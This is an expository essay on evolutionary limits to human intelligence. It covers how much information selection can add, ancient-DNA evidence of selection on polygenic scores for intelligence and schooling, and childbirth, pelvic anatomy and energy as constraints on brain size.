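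Strong selection is inefficient because much of it only makes an allele spread faster, which adds nothing to the final result. Suppose that in a population of 100, only carriers of one new allele reproduce. The allele reaches fixation in one generation, and the population gains 6.6 bits, or one bit per unit of selection. Very weak selection makes fixation only slightly more likely, but it can gain up to 100 bits per unit of selection. Kimura and Worden's limits were much stricter because their calculations left out drift. In one of Hledík and colleagues' simulations, weak selection on 1,000 sites maintained 88 bits in a population of only 40, using about a thousandth of a bit of selection per generation. Fitness effects in that simulation combined by multiplication, as Worden said they should.

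For an effective population size of 10,000 and modest variation in fitness, the new limit allows 600 bits per generation, or 48 million since early *Homo*. Hledík and colleagues doubt that human evolution came close to this rate, because some selection was probably strong and some later reversed itself. The limit also doesn't account for whether the necessary mutations occurred. The gap between 8,000 and 48 million bits is so wide that we cannot tell from theory alone whether a shortage of information held back the brain. We also cannot simply count the sites under selection, because Peck and Waxman (2025) show in *How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* that this method is unreliable when genes interact.

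### Few bits can make a large difference

Even if Worden's low estimate is right, a little new design could have made a large difference to intelligence. The number of bits measures how precisely selection has specified a feature, and is a poor guide to the size of that feature's effect. For example, nerve cells come from dividing precursor cells, so one more round of division can roughly double their number. Choosing among sixteen numbers of rounds takes only four bits. Bostrom and Sandberg infer from the rapid growth of the human brain that fairly simple genetic mechanisms must control its size, and Worden himself thinks we mostly have more of the circuits that other primates have.

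Worden is less willing to accept that a small change could have had a large effect on language. Johan Bolhuis, Noam Chomsky and colleagues have argued that language became possible when humans acquired, in a single step, the ability to combine words into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. Worden calculates that if this ability needed 24 bits of new design, the chance of it appearing in a population of about 8,000 was one in 2,048 in any one generation. He thinks that fewer than 24 bits would be remarkably little for something so important, and rejects the theory. But the importance of an ability does not indicate how many bits it needs. Even if this one needed 24, it would be expected to appear about six times in the 12,000 generations since the earliest known *Homo sapiens*.

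If so little new design separates us from other apes, a similarly small amount might raise intelligence again. The simplest such change, growing more of the same brain tissue, would require a larger head at birth and more food.

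## Faster change through many genes at once

A population can become more intelligent without larger brains or new mutations. Thousands of alleles affect intelligence, and everyone carries a mixture of helpful and unhelpful ones. If each helpful allele becomes slightly more common, average intelligence rises, even if none of them spreads to the whole population. Selection can act immediately on *standing variation*, the genetic differences already present in a population. This is the strongest objection to the argument that useful mutations spread too slowly for selection to have achieved much.

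### How selection on a trait is divided among its alleles

Suppose each standard deviation of intelligence raises fitness by 2 per cent, and each copy of an allele adds 0.01 standard deviations, or 0.15 IQ points. The allele's selection coefficient is then 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002. In a population of 10,000, a new allele with an advantage this small would take about 99,000 generations, or 2.5 million years, to spread to everyone. That is longer than the time since the main growth of the brain began.

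Suppose that 10,000 sites have alleles like this one, and that the helpful and unhelpful versions are equally common at each. Together these sites account for half of the variation in intelligence, so its heritability is 0.5. In one generation, selection raises the frequency of each helpful allele by *sp*(1 − *p*), or 0.00005, from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Each person has two copies of every site, so each site adds 2 × 0.01 × 0.00005, or a millionth of a standard deviation, to the average. Together the 10,000 sites add 0.01 standard deviations, as the breeder's equation predicts.

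In this example, the frequency of each helpful allele rises from 50 to 52 per cent over 400 generations, about the time since farming began. Average intelligence rises by four standard deviations, or 60 IQ points. Real alleles differ in their effects and frequencies, and selection rarely pushes the same way for so long, but the example shows how little each allele's frequency has to change for the average to rise a lot.

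Nobody could detect this selection by looking at a single site. With an effective population size of 10,000, drift would typically move an allele's frequency by about seven percentage points over the same period, while selection would move it by about two, so many helpful alleles would become rarer. But drift makes some helpful alleles more common and others rarer, so its effects on the average largely cancel. It would typically shift the average by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with four for selection.

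### Watching selection in ancient DNA

Until recently, geneticists had too few ancient genomes to look for such small changes. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and neighbouring regions over the past 18,000 years, and 6,438 living people. They published new data for 10,016 of the ancient people.

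The main difficulty was migration. About 4,500 years ago, for example, herders from the steppe north of the Black Sea moved into Europe in large numbers, and the frequencies of almost all alleles changed at once. An allele could become much more common in this way without being useful. For each of 9.7 million variants, Akbari and colleagues therefore fitted the equation

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* + *st* + *g*

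Here *p* is the allele's frequency in the population a person belonged to, *t* is when that person lived, and *α* is a constant. The term *g* accounts for the person's genetic similarity to the rest of the sample, which reflects migration and shared ancestry. Steady selection multiplies the ratio of copies of the new allele to copies of the old one by the same factor every generation, so the logarithm of the ratio follows a straight line over time with slope *s*. The test is whether a nonzero slope fits the data significantly better than a slope of zero.

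David Reich, the study's senior author, explained the idea in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Why the Bronze Age was an inflection point in human evolution* (2026). He thinks of the data as coming from many small, separate populations, such as a group in Britain or Hungary that had few newcomers for several centuries. If the same allele became more common in many of these groups, selection is a much better explanation than chance.

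Akbari and colleagues found 479 places in the genome, or *loci*, where they put the probability of selection above 99 per cent. No earlier study of ancient DNA had found more than 21. The small number had been a puzzle, and The Infinitesimal's *Where are the recent selective sweeps?* (2024) described the famous examples of recent human adaptation as exceptionally rare. With a looser threshold, at which half of the signals are probably false, Akbari and colleagues found 7,689 loci outside a crowded region of immune genes, which implies that about 3,800 are real.

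They set the threshold using independent evidence of whether variants affect known traits in living people. Variants with stronger signals of selection were more likely to affect some known trait, but only up to a certain point. If many of the signals beyond that point were false, a stricter threshold would have removed them, and the proportion of variants affecting a trait would have kept rising. Of 38 loci that had met the standard in at least one of five previous studies, only 18 passed this test.

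Even so, steady selection in one direction explains only about 2 per cent of the changes in allele frequency. The rest comes from migration, drift and selection that changed direction.

### Why few alleles reached fixation

The typical selection coefficient at the 479 loci was 0.86 per cent. Akbari and colleagues scale it to a person with two copies of the allele, so each copy accounts for about 0.43 per cent. At that rate an allele would rise from 1 to 99 per cent frequency in about 2,100 generations, or 53,000 years. If selection had been this strong and widespread for long, many alleles should have finished spreading by now.

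Few new alleles have spread quickly to everyone. When one does, which geneticists call a *classic sweep*, it carries the neighbouring DNA with it and leaves a long stretch in which people hardly differ. The anthropologist John Hawks, in *How human evolution has been speeding up* (2026), points out that 100,000 years of such selection would have left hundreds of these stretches, but they are very rare. Reich described a 2016 study that searched for places in the genome where nearly everyone alive shares a recent ancestor, and found none where that ancestor lived less than about 400,000 years ago.

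Akbari and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that selection often changed direction. For example, an allele of the gene *TYK2* makes severe tuberculosis much more likely in people with two copies. It rose from almost nothing to 9 per cent of the population between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, and has since fallen to 3 per cent, perhaps because tuberculosis became common. At most a third of the signals of selection are consistent with a new mutation that selection has favoured ever since it arose.

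The other explanation is that selection became stronger after people took up farming. Selection on immune and metabolic traits was stronger from the Bronze Age onward, starting about 5,000 years ago, than before farming. Hawks and his colleagues had argued in 2007, from the DNA of living people, that human evolution had sped up. They attributed this to new ways of life and to population growth, since more people produce more useful mutations.

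A lack of sweeps for intelligence would be unsurprising even if selection had been strong. Once the average reaches its optimum, people above and below it tend to have fewer children, and the helpful alleles lose their steady advantage while most are still far from fixation. Selection then works against variation, with a coefficient that depends on the square of an allele's effect (about 0.0001 for an effect of 0.01). In the theory that Akbari and colleagues cite, a population takes about 100 generations to adjust to a new optimum, but individual alleles then take 10,000 to 100,000 generations to disappear or reach fixation. The rarity of sweeps is therefore poor evidence that intelligence stayed the same.

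### The scores for intelligence and schooling

The 479 loci provide little direct evidence about intelligence. They include an unusually large number of variants that affect immunity, but no detectable excess of variants that affect mental traits. Akbari and colleagues think this is because so many alleles influence the brain that most have effects too small to detect one at a time. They therefore also looked for trends in polygenic scores.

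They applied three tests to the results of each of 563 genetic studies of living people. The first measured the change in the ordinary score, which gives more weight to alleles with larger effects. The second used only the direction of each allele's effect, so that errors in the effect sizes would matter less. The third measured whether alleles that raise the trait today tended to have higher selection coefficients. The intelligence, income and schooling scores rose significantly on all three tests.

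| Polygenic score | Change over 10,000 years, in standard deviations of the score |
|---|---|
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Intelligence tests | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Body fat percentage | −1.04 ± 0.13 |
| Brain volume | No significant change |

The figures after the ± signs are standard errors, so the rise in the intelligence score is about six times its standard error. The rise also came from a very large number of alleles. Akbari and colleagues had to remove between 449 and 1,056 loci before the trends in intelligence, income and schooling were no longer significant.

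Most of the rise happened more than 2,000 years ago. Reich said that selection on the intelligence score was strongest between 4,000 and 2,000 years ago, when it was raising the score at a rate of two standard deviations per 10,000 years. At that rate, the score would have risen by about 0.4 standard deviations in those 2,000 years, more than half of the total rise. He and his colleagues detected no selection on the score in the last 2,000 years.

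The selection needed for this was weak. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations over 400 generations is 0.00185 per generation. People one standard deviation above average on the score needed only about 0.2 per cent more surviving children than average. If the average was two, that is one extra child for every 270 such people. Selection against the schooling score in twentieth-century Iceland was more than ten times as strong.

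The lack of a significant change in brain volume could mean that selection improved the brain's wiring without changing its size, but the study could easily have missed a small change. The genetic correlation between brain volume and schooling is 0.26. If brain volume changed only because it shares alleles with schooling, its score should have risen by about 0.26 × 0.63, or 0.16 standard deviations. If the standard error was similar to the others, a change that small would not have been significant.

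### Could hidden migration explain the trend?

Height shows how easily migration can look like selection. The height score had a highly significant trend over time before it was corrected for ancestry, but no significant trend afterward. The same error could have affected the schooling and intelligence scores if the correction was incomplete.

To test this, Akbari and colleagues compared the effects of alleles on schooling, as estimated in studies of East Asians, with the selection coefficients from western Eurasia. Suppose an allele is more common in one part of Europe, where people also stay longer at school. In a European study, the allele might wrongly appear to increase schooling, and an ancient migration from the same area might then look like selection for schooling. An East Asian study would not have the same error, because East Asia had a different history of migration. All three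 tests still showed a clear rise.

They also used studies that compare members of the same family. A child inherits one of each parent's two alleles at random, so these studies can separate an allele's effect on the child from the effects of ancestry and upbringing. The schooling score rose on all three tests here too, but the evidence was much weaker, with *P* values between 0.016 and 0.029. Such values would be unremarkable in a search through hundreds of traits. Family studies are small, so we would expect a weak result even if the trend is real.

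Together these checks make it unlikely that migration produced the whole trend. They are less direct evidence about intelligence, because the detailed East Asian check and the family check were both done on schooling.

Hawks also points out that the model assumes constant selection on each allele, so it will have missed many alleles for which selection changed in strength or direction. If anything, the number of selected loci is too low. His more serious concern is that scores can be a poor guide to what people in other populations, including ancient ones, were like. Many variants in a score have no effect of their own and only tend to occur near an allele that does, and that association can differ between populations. Scores also omit alleles that once mattered but have since disappeared. The test that used only the direction of each effect gave similar results, but this helps only a little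 because it depends on the same variants.

Ancient DNA from other regions may show how general the pattern is. Barton, Rohland and colleagues tested about seven million variants in 1,862 ancient people from East Eurasia (*Convergent natural selection at both ends of Eurasia*, 2026).

### What did selection favour?

For most of the past 10,000 years, nobody in the sample went to school or took an intelligence test. The Broad Institute's announcement of the study, *Massive ancient-DNA study reveals natural selection has accelerated in recent human evolution* (2026), says the results "do not mean that Europeans evolved to be smarter or healthier", because an allele linked to schooling or income now must have meant something else in the Stone Age. This reasoning is stronger for income than for intelligence, since people needed to solve problems long before intelligence tests existed. But selection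 could still have favoured these alleles for another effect.

Selection might have acted on any of several traits. One is metabolism, because the alleles that predict more schooling and higher test scores overlap heavily with those that predict a lower risk of type 2 diabetes. Akbari and colleagues also divided the genetic influences on schooling into those that work through cognitive ability and those that do not. They found selection on both, with no significant difference between the two, so the data cannot show whether clearer thinking or something like persistence mattered more.

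Reich suggests that the common factor might be a tendency to plan ahead and delay rewards. Some parents have many children and invest little in each, while others have fewer and invest more. Which strategy leaves more descendants depends on how hard it is for children to survive, so selection might have made the same alleles more common in one period and less common in another. He calls this speculation, but it would explain why selection went in a different direction in modern Iceland.

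Hawks gives a more social explanation. He thinks the people who left the most descendants were those who made life in larger groups work, put up with poor new foods and looked after animals. Alleles slightly associated with those choices would have spread as a result. Neither explanation rules out selection for intelligence, since planning and living in large groups both use it.

### From a score to IQ points

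A rise of one standard deviation in a polygenic score corresponds to a much smaller rise in the trait. On Dwarkesh Podcast, the host took a rise of one standard deviation in the score to mean that the median person had moved to about the 85th percentile for something like intelligence. The median person did move that far on the score, but the score predicts only a small part of the differences in intelligence.

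The conversion depends on how well the score predicts test results today. If it accounts for 10 per cent of the variation, its correlation with test results is the square root of 0.1, or about 0.32, so one standard deviation of the score corresponds to 0.32 standard deviations of IQ. The rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score then predicts a rise of 0.23 standard deviations in IQ, or 3.5 points. An average person today would be at the 77th percentile of the score among people of 10,000 years ago, but their predicted IQ would be only at the 59th percentile.

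This estimate could be too low, because the score misses most of the relevant alleles. If the heritability of intelligence is 0.5 and the score accounts for 10 per cent of the variation in intelligence, it captures a fifth of the genetic variation. If selection acted on intelligence itself, and so moved the missing alleles in the same way, the full genetic change would be five times as large. The table compares this result with the one from a less accurate score.

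| Share of variation in IQ that the score predicts | Rise from the score alone | Rise if the missing alleles followed the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 2.5 points | 25 points |
| 10 per cent | 3.5 points | 18 points |

A less accurate score lowers the smaller estimate, because each standard deviation of the score predicts fewer IQ points, and raises the larger one, because the score leaves more of the genetic change unmeasured. The larger estimates are much less secure. If selection acted on metabolism or family size, the alleles for intelligence that the score misses need not have changed in the same way. Even the smaller estimates assume that the alleles had the same effects in ancient people as they do now.

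Both columns concern genetic tendencies in today's environment and cannot show how ancient people thought. The study also cannot be used to compare populations, because it measures change over time within one region. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) explains why geneticists' controls are a reason not to use polygenic scores for such comparisons.

### A rate that could not have lasted

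If the intelligence score had risen at the same rate for a million years, it would have gone up by 74 standard deviations. That would be about 350 IQ points, even by the conversion that gives 3.5 points for the past 10,000 years. Selection on these alleles must therefore have been weaker for most of that time, or often in the opposite direction. The same was true of brain volume, which rose by only about 0.00014 standard deviations per generation during its main periods of growth, about one-thirteenth as fast as the score.

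This faster change weakens the idea that selection had too little time to raise human intelligence to its ancestral optimum. If selection closes 2 per cent of the gap between the average and the optimum in each generation, only 13 per cent of the gap remains after 100 generations, or 2,500 years. Over hundreds of thousands of years, a trait with this much standing variation should stay fairly close to its optimum unless the optimum keeps moving.

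Lack of time is still a good explanation for why some improvements are missing. Reich distinguishes traits that depend on many common alleles from those that need one particular mutation, such as the ability to digest milk as an adult. Selection on existing genetic variation can quickly adjust the kind of brain we already have, but a new mechanism in nerve cells might have to wait for a mutation that nobody carries yet. That wait would be much shorter now, because the population is so large that nearly every possible change to a single DNA letter arises in each generation.

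If the rise in the score reflects a rise in intelligence, people 10,000 years ago were not at a fixed optimum. The most likely reason is that farming and larger societies changed the benefits or drawbacks of intelligence. The average may have reached the new optimum by 2,000 years ago, which would explain why the rise stopped, but new drawbacks could also have cancelled the benefits.

The optimal level of intelligence changes with how people live, so the level that evolved is a poor guide to the highest level biologically possible. A limit set by what human genomes can do would have been the same before and after farming began, so it cannot explain why average intelligence settled at one level and then rose to another.

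The rise in IQ does not show that the ceiling is far away. Even the larger estimates, 18 to 25 points, are within the range of differences between living people, so the rise required no genome better than some that already existed. Reich thinks there is "more room at the top" for many traits, because selection could still move their averages, but he expects that pushing them much further would have serious drawbacks. Those drawbacks might appear only in people with far more of the helpful alleles than anyone has had so far, and a small shift in the average would not reveal them.

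## Childbirth as a limit on brain size

An evolved level of intelligence is a ceiling only if the drawbacks that stopped it from rising would remain even with plenty of food and good medical care. Childbirth looks like such a drawback, because a baby's head has to pass through a ring of bone in its mother's pelvis, which seems a more permanent obstacle than a shortage of food. Popular accounts often conclude that human heads are already as large as birth allows, and that human intelligence is therefore near its limit.

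### Washburn's dilemma

This argument comes from the *obstetrical dilemma*, the hypothesis that the pelvis is a compromise between walking upright and giving birth to large-headed babies. The American anthropologist Sherwood Washburn proposed it in 1960. It has four steps:

1. Our ancestors walked upright long before their brains grew much, and upright walking favoured a compact pelvis with a narrow birth canal.
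2. Brains then grew, and the heads of newborns grew with them.
3. A wider pelvis would have made birth easier but walking less efficient, so selection could not simply widen it.
4. Selection instead favoured mothers who gave birth at an earlier stage of the baby's development, while the head could still get through. Much of the brain's growth moved to the time after birth, which is why human newborns are so helpless.

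Washburn was explaining how brains kept growing despite the constraint of the pelvis. The popular argument includes his point that the birth canal is narrow but omits his last step, which explains how brains could grow larger anyway.

Measurements of men and women contradict the claim that a wide pelvis makes walking inefficient. When a walker lifts one foot, the body's weight tips the trunk towards the unsupported side, and muscles on the outside of the hip have to hold it level. In theory, if the hip joints are further apart, the weight acts on a longer lever and the muscles have to pull harder. *Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 15 men and women, the lever's actual length had no relation to the width of the pelvis, because the way people push against the ground and move their lower legs also affects it. Most studies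 have also found that women use no more energy than men to walk or run, despite their wider pelves.

Dunsworth and colleagues then worked out how much wider the birth canal would have to be for a human baby to be born with as developed a brain as a chimpanzee's. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 40 per cent of its adult size, while a newborn human's is less than 30 per cent. To reach 40 per cent, a human newborn would need a brain of 640 millilitres instead of 350 to 400. Volume grows with the cube of diameter, so a brain 70 per cent larger needs a head only about 20 per cent wider. They put the extra width at less than 3 centimetres, which is within the range found among living women. If walking were the only obstacle, selection could apparently have widened the canal a good deal.

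### A limit set by the mother's energy

Human pregnancy lasts 38 to 40 weeks, compared with 32 in chimpanzees and 37 to 38 in gorillas and orangutans. Dunsworth and colleagues compared 21 primate species and calculated that human pregnancy is 37 days longer than a woman's body mass would predict. Newborns also have larger brains than their mothers' size would predict. The brain is a small fraction of its adult size at birth because the adult brain is so large, not because pregnancy is unusually short.

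They proposed that birth happens when the fetus is about to need more energy than its mother can supply. Over long periods, most people can use energy at no more than 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate. A pregnant woman reaches twice her resting rate by the sixth month and stays at about that level. The energy needs of the fetus grow exponentially, and one more month of pregnancy would probably take her past the limit. After birth the baby grows more slowly, so a nursing mother can keep up. On this view, the mother's energy supply limited the size of the newborn's head, and the pelvis adapted to fit it.

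Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) object in *Take it to the limit* that the proposed threshold of 2.1 times the resting metabolic rate comes from one small study. Tour de France cyclists reach four to five times their resting rate. This shows that human bodies can exceed the threshold, but it doesn't show that pregnant women could do so for months.

A limit on energy might explain when birth happens, but it doesn't explain why the baby fits so tightly through the birth canal. If selection was free to widen the canal, it should have left some room to spare. Dunsworth and colleagues raise this problem and suggest that widening the canal might make prolapse (organs sagging through the bottom of the pelvis) more likely, or that richer diets have recently made babies larger. *There is an obstetrical dilemma*, which defends a broader version of Washburn's idea, accepts that pregnancy is not cut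 short but argues that the canal can still be a compromise.

### Why selection tolerates obstructed births

Labour is obstructed in 3 to 6 per cent of human births, mostly because the baby's head or shoulders are too large for the mother's pelvis. Without medical care, this often kills the mother, the baby or both. *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans* (Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues, 2016) offers an explanation of why selection has not made obstructed labour rare.

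Let *D* be the size of the baby minus the size of the birth canal, so that the baby fits if *D* is below zero. Larger babies are more likely to survive, and a narrower canal may benefit the mother, so fitness rises steadily as *D* increases toward zero. If *D* is above zero, the baby cannot get out, and in the model fitness drops abruptly to zero.

If every birth were the same, the best value of *D* would be just below zero. But *D* varies widely because it depends on the genes of both parents, the mother's own growth and the length of the pregnancy. When the population's average moves closer to zero, most babies become slightly fitter, but *D* rises above zero for a few more of them. Suppose fitness is 1 for a baby that only just fits, and 0.1 lower for each standard deviation below that. The table compares three averages.

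| Average of *D*, in standard deviations below the edge | Births obstructed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 15.9 per cent | 0.73 |
| 1.7 | 4.5 per cent | 0.78 |
| 3.0 | 0.1 per cent | 0.70 |

The best average is about 1.7 standard deviations below the edge, where the gain and the loss from moving closer are equal. Moving closer by a hundredth of a standard deviation would add 0.001 to the fitness of each of the 95.5 per cent of babies who fit, an average gain of about 0.00095 over all births. It would also push about 0.095 per cent of babies over the edge. Each of them would lose a fitness of 1, so the average loss would also be about 0.00095. Selection therefore settles where 4.5 per cent of births are obstructed.

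Even a small advantage to a larger baby or a narrower canal can lead to obstructed births. Slopes between 0.05 and 0.13 give obstruction rates of 2 to 6 per cent. When Mitteroecker and colleagues included both sexes, a slope of 0.1 led to obstruction in 11.1 per cent of births, because men carry the same alleles but never give birth.

In the model, women would continue to die in childbirth at any head size, as long as slightly larger newborns or slightly narrower birth canals had some advantage. This weakens the common argument that heads have reached their limit because so many women have died in childbirth.

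### The prediction about caesarean sections

A safe caesarean section removes the cliff, but the advantage of a larger baby or a narrower canal may remain. The average of *D* should then rise. Mitteroecker and colleagues assumed that 3 per cent of babies were too large at the start and that *D* has a heritability of 0.5. With these values, the breeder's equation gives a shift of 0.04 standard deviations per generation. After two generations, roughly the time for which caesareans have been routine and safe in industrialised countries, 3.6 per cent of babies would be too large, an increase of 20 per cent. The version of the model that includes both sexes gives an increase of 9 per cent. Mitteroecker and colleagues present these figures only as orders of magnitude.

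The obstetrician Richard Grossman, in *Are human heads getting larger?* (2017), replied that they had cited no evidence that newborn heads had grown. He also doubted that there was a cliff. Soft tissue, as well as bone, can obstruct a birth, and a woman who pushes for longer may deliver a baby that seemed stuck, though possibly with an injury. A gentler slope would change the model's numbers, but some babies would still be too large as long as fitness fell faster above the best fit than below it.

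Grossman attributes the rise in caesareans to obesity, fear of lawsuits and the decline of forceps deliveries. He may well be right, but the prediction concerns only babies who cannot fit through the birth canal, and surgeons perform caesareans for many other reasons. *‘Everyone in my family has C-sections’* puts the caesarean rate at more than one birth in five worldwide and nearly one in three in the United States, several times the rate of obstructed labour.

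The evidence offered for the prediction is weak. The University of Vienna's *Risk of Caesarean section is heritable* cites studies in which women born by caesarean were up to twice as likely to need one themselves. The model predicts this, but so does any theory in which daughters inherit their mothers' build. Shared family attitudes to surgery may also contribute.

Watson and colleagues tested the model more directly by comparing Swiss births from 1896 to 1939 with French births from 2011 to 2013. They found that the share of births at risk rose from 0.05 to 14.6 per cent. The rise is far too large for relaxed selection to explain. On a normal curve, it is a shift of about 2.2 standard deviations in four generations, about 14 times what the model predicts even if caesareans had been routine throughout. KLI's *New Publication* (2026), a notice from an Austrian research institute where two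 of the researchers work, nevertheless describes the results as strong support for the model.

Differences between the two countries may explain part of the rise, and diet probably explains more. Light, Virdee and colleagues explain in *Obstructed Labor, Evolution, and Health Disparities* (2024) that girls who grow up undernourished tend to have smaller pelves. If they eat too much as adults, they also tend to have larger babies. Rickets, a bone disease caused by a lack of vitamin D, deformed many women's pelves in industrial cities. The size and shape of the pelvis therefore depend more on diet than they seem to.

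### Other primates and other mammals

If large brains and upright walking caused difficult births, animals with neither should give birth easily. A diagram based on the primatologist Adolph Schultz's measurements from the 1940s seemed to support this, but it overstated the room in great apes' birth canals. It showed the newborn's head nearly filling the opening of the mother's pelvis in humans and leaving plenty of room in great apes. Schultz had measured every species between the points that matter in humans, but in other primates a lower part of the sacrum, the bone at the base of the spine, narrows the canal.

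Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, repeated the comparison with three-dimensional measurements of 130 females from 29 species. They measured the pelvic opening at the part that constrains birth in each species, which gave sizes for other primates that were 11 per cent smaller on average than those from the old method. Humans still had the tightest fit among the apes, because our newborns' heads are large and our pelvic openings are small for our body size, but bushbabies, squirrel monkeys and patas monkeys had even tighter fits. In squirrel monkeys, the area of the newborn's head was 1.92 times that of the opening.

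Such a head can get through only because the opening stretches. During labour the ligaments loosen and the hip bones separate, which doubles the area of the opening in squirrel monkeys and increases it by 30 per cent in baboons. Many monkeys are also born face first, so a smaller cross-section of the head has to pass through. Upright walking may prevent this much stretching in humans, because our hips carry the whole weight of the trunk.

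Torres-Tamayo and colleagues warn that a tight fit between the baby's head and the mother's pelvis is not a direct measure of how difficult birth is. In one captive colony of squirrel monkeys, 16 per cent of infants were stillborn. But in a group of Japanese macaques, which also have a tight fit, observers recorded no deaths linked to birth in 27 years.

Researchers disagree about how tightly chimpanzee newborns fit through the birth canal. Another recent study found the fit about as tight as in humans, but it measured the canal lower down, where the sacrum can tilt out of the way. In women this tilt adds 1 to 2 centimetres to an outlet of about 10 centimetres, and nobody knows how much it adds in other apes.

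Grunstra (2026), in *Humans are not unique*, studied birth records instead of bones. Her data on people, farm animals, zoo animals and wild mammals show difficult births throughout the placental mammals, including in the wild. Several species have rates at least as high as ours. Babies too large for the birth canal are especially common in species whose young are large and well developed at birth. Large brains and upright walking cannot explain these cases, but the cliff-edge model can, because it requires only that larger newborns survive better.

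The rates are hard to compare because doctors and vets define a difficult birth differently and breeders have changed farm animals. But the wild cases are enough to refute the idea that selection would have eliminated obstructed births if our ancestors had not walked upright.

### Walking or the pelvic floor?

The human birth canal is narrower than expected for an ape of our size, and the best candidate for explaining this is now the pelvic floor, the layer of muscle and connective tissue across the bottom of the pelvis. These muscles mostly move the tail in four-legged mammals, but in upright humans they hold up the abdominal organs and, during pregnancy, the baby. A wider canal leaves a larger gap for them to span.

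*The genetic architecture of and evolutionary constraints on the human pelvic form* (Xu, Kun and colleagues, 2025) tested several explanations at once. The researchers trained a computer model to measure the pelvis in body scans of 31,115 people from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, and compared the results with DNA and medical records. They found 180 places in the genome associated with the shape of the pelvis, and genes accounted for 32 to 48 per cent of the variation in its proportions. Selection could therefore have widened the birth canal if that had been an advantage overall.

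Women with narrower birth canals were more likely to have obstructed labour and emergency caesareans. Wider canals were associated with more prolapse, incontinence and hip arthritis, and with slower walking, but also with less back pain. The slower walking gives Washburn some support, although Dunsworth and colleagues considered energy use rather than walking speed. Everyone in the sample was at least 40, and problems that begin after a woman has had her last child would matter less to selection. KLI reports that a 2026 review by Barbara Fischer and a colleague, based on clinical evidence, models and comparisons between species, also found a strong association between wide canals and pelvic floor disorders.

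Neanderthals provide a separate test because they had large-headed babies, as we do, but a differently shaped pelvis. In *Insights into Neanderthal development, childbirth, and locomotion*, Zollikofer, Ponce de León and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the pelvises of a young woman from Spain and an 18-month-old child from Syria. They compared the woman's pelvis with those of two other Neanderthal adults and 112 living people, and the child's with those of 34 living children.

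Neanderthals and modern humans had much the same difference in birth canal size between the sexes, but they differed in the parts of the pelvis that affect walking. If childbirth had competed mainly with walking, women's larger canals should also have moved their hip joints further apart for a pelvis of a given size, but in living people they do not. Women have smaller balls at the tops of their thigh bones and more slender bone beside the canal, which makes room for the larger canal.

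Zollikofer and colleagues conclude that for at least several hundred thousand years the main conflict has probably been between childbirth and the pelvic floor. Their evidence is partly indirect because fossils preserve no muscle, and their adult Neanderthal sample is only three people. But their conclusion fits the medical records of living women. Upright posture may still affect the shape of the birth canal. According to *The evolution of pelvic canal shape and rotational birth in humans*, an upper opening that was longer from front to back would let babies pass through without turning, but would make an upright body less stable.

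The argument about brain size is much the same whether walking or the pelvic floor kept the birth canal narrow, because both explanations mean that larger newborn heads had a serious drawback.

### From the newborn's head to the adult's brain

The birth canal constrains the head only at birth, when the brain has a volume of 350 to 400 millilitres. The adult average is 1,330, so at least 70 per cent of the brain's growth happens afterwards. A newborn chimpanzee's brain is about 160 millilitres, or 40 per cent of the adult's 405. The human brain is therefore about 2.3 times as large as a chimpanzee's at birth and 3.3 times as large in adulthood. If our distant ancestors grew like chimpanzees, evolution has already enlarged the adult brain much more than the newborn's.

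More brain growth after birth would not require a wider birth canal. If the average adult brain became 20 per cent larger, or about 1,600 millilitres, while newborn brains stayed at 375 millilitres, newborn brains would be 23 per cent of adult size instead of 28. If newborn brains also became 20 per cent larger, the newborn's head would be only 6 per cent wider, or roughly half a centimetre. That could still endanger a baby that only just fits. But Xu and colleagues found that head width and the width of the mother's canal are genetically correlated, so selection for larger heads would also tend to widen the canal.

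Brain growth after birth has its own drawbacks. A child whose brain grows faster needs more food each day, and one whose brain grows for longer depends on others for more years and becomes a parent later. Human babies cannot cling to their mothers as young apes do, so mothers need help from fathers, grandparents or other adults. These drawbacks may have kept adult brains from evolving to be larger, but how serious they are depends on food, safety and how much help is available.

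Being born helpless may also have benefits. *The evolution of human altriciality and brain development in comparative context* describes the common view that helplessness at birth makes the brain more adaptable, because a child's surroundings can shape the connections between nerve cells while much of the brain is still growing. If so, the shift of brain growth to after birth, which helped a large head fit through a narrow birth canal, may also have made people better at learning.

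Caesareans remove much of the remaining limit, because where they are safe, a baby too large for the birth canal can usually survive. The operation still has risks, such as a tear in the womb or an abnormal placenta in a later pregnancy. It also would not help if newborn size is limited by how fast the mother's body can use energy, as Dunsworth and colleagues believe. Extra food might not help with that limit either. But the energy limit applies directly only to growth before birth and, through nursing, in the first months after it.

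The popular argument is therefore right that childbirth made larger newborn heads dangerous, and this danger probably helped set the ancestral optimum for brain size at birth. But the danger is little reason to think that adult brains could not be larger. It is even less reason to think that people could not be more intelligent, because brain volume is only weakly related to test scores and better wiring need not make the head bigger.

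## Energy, wiring and the limits of nerve cells

A brain that does most of its growing after birth is less limited by the narrow birth canal, but it still needs food. Food shortages could have lowered the level of intelligence that was best for our ancestors, but not the highest level that biology allows. Large brains also have drawbacks that come from the physics of nerve cells, which neither better food nor surgical birth can remove.

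### How much energy a brain uses

An adult human's brain makes up about 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest. The brain uses only 3 to 4 per cent in most mammals and about 8 per cent in monkeys and apes, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

The human share is high because we have so many neurons, or nerve cells. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, divided the glucose used by the brains of six rodent and primate species by the number of neurons in each. A human has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse, but energy use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent across the six species. A billion neurons need about 6 kilocalories a day, so the 86 billion in a human brain need about 516.

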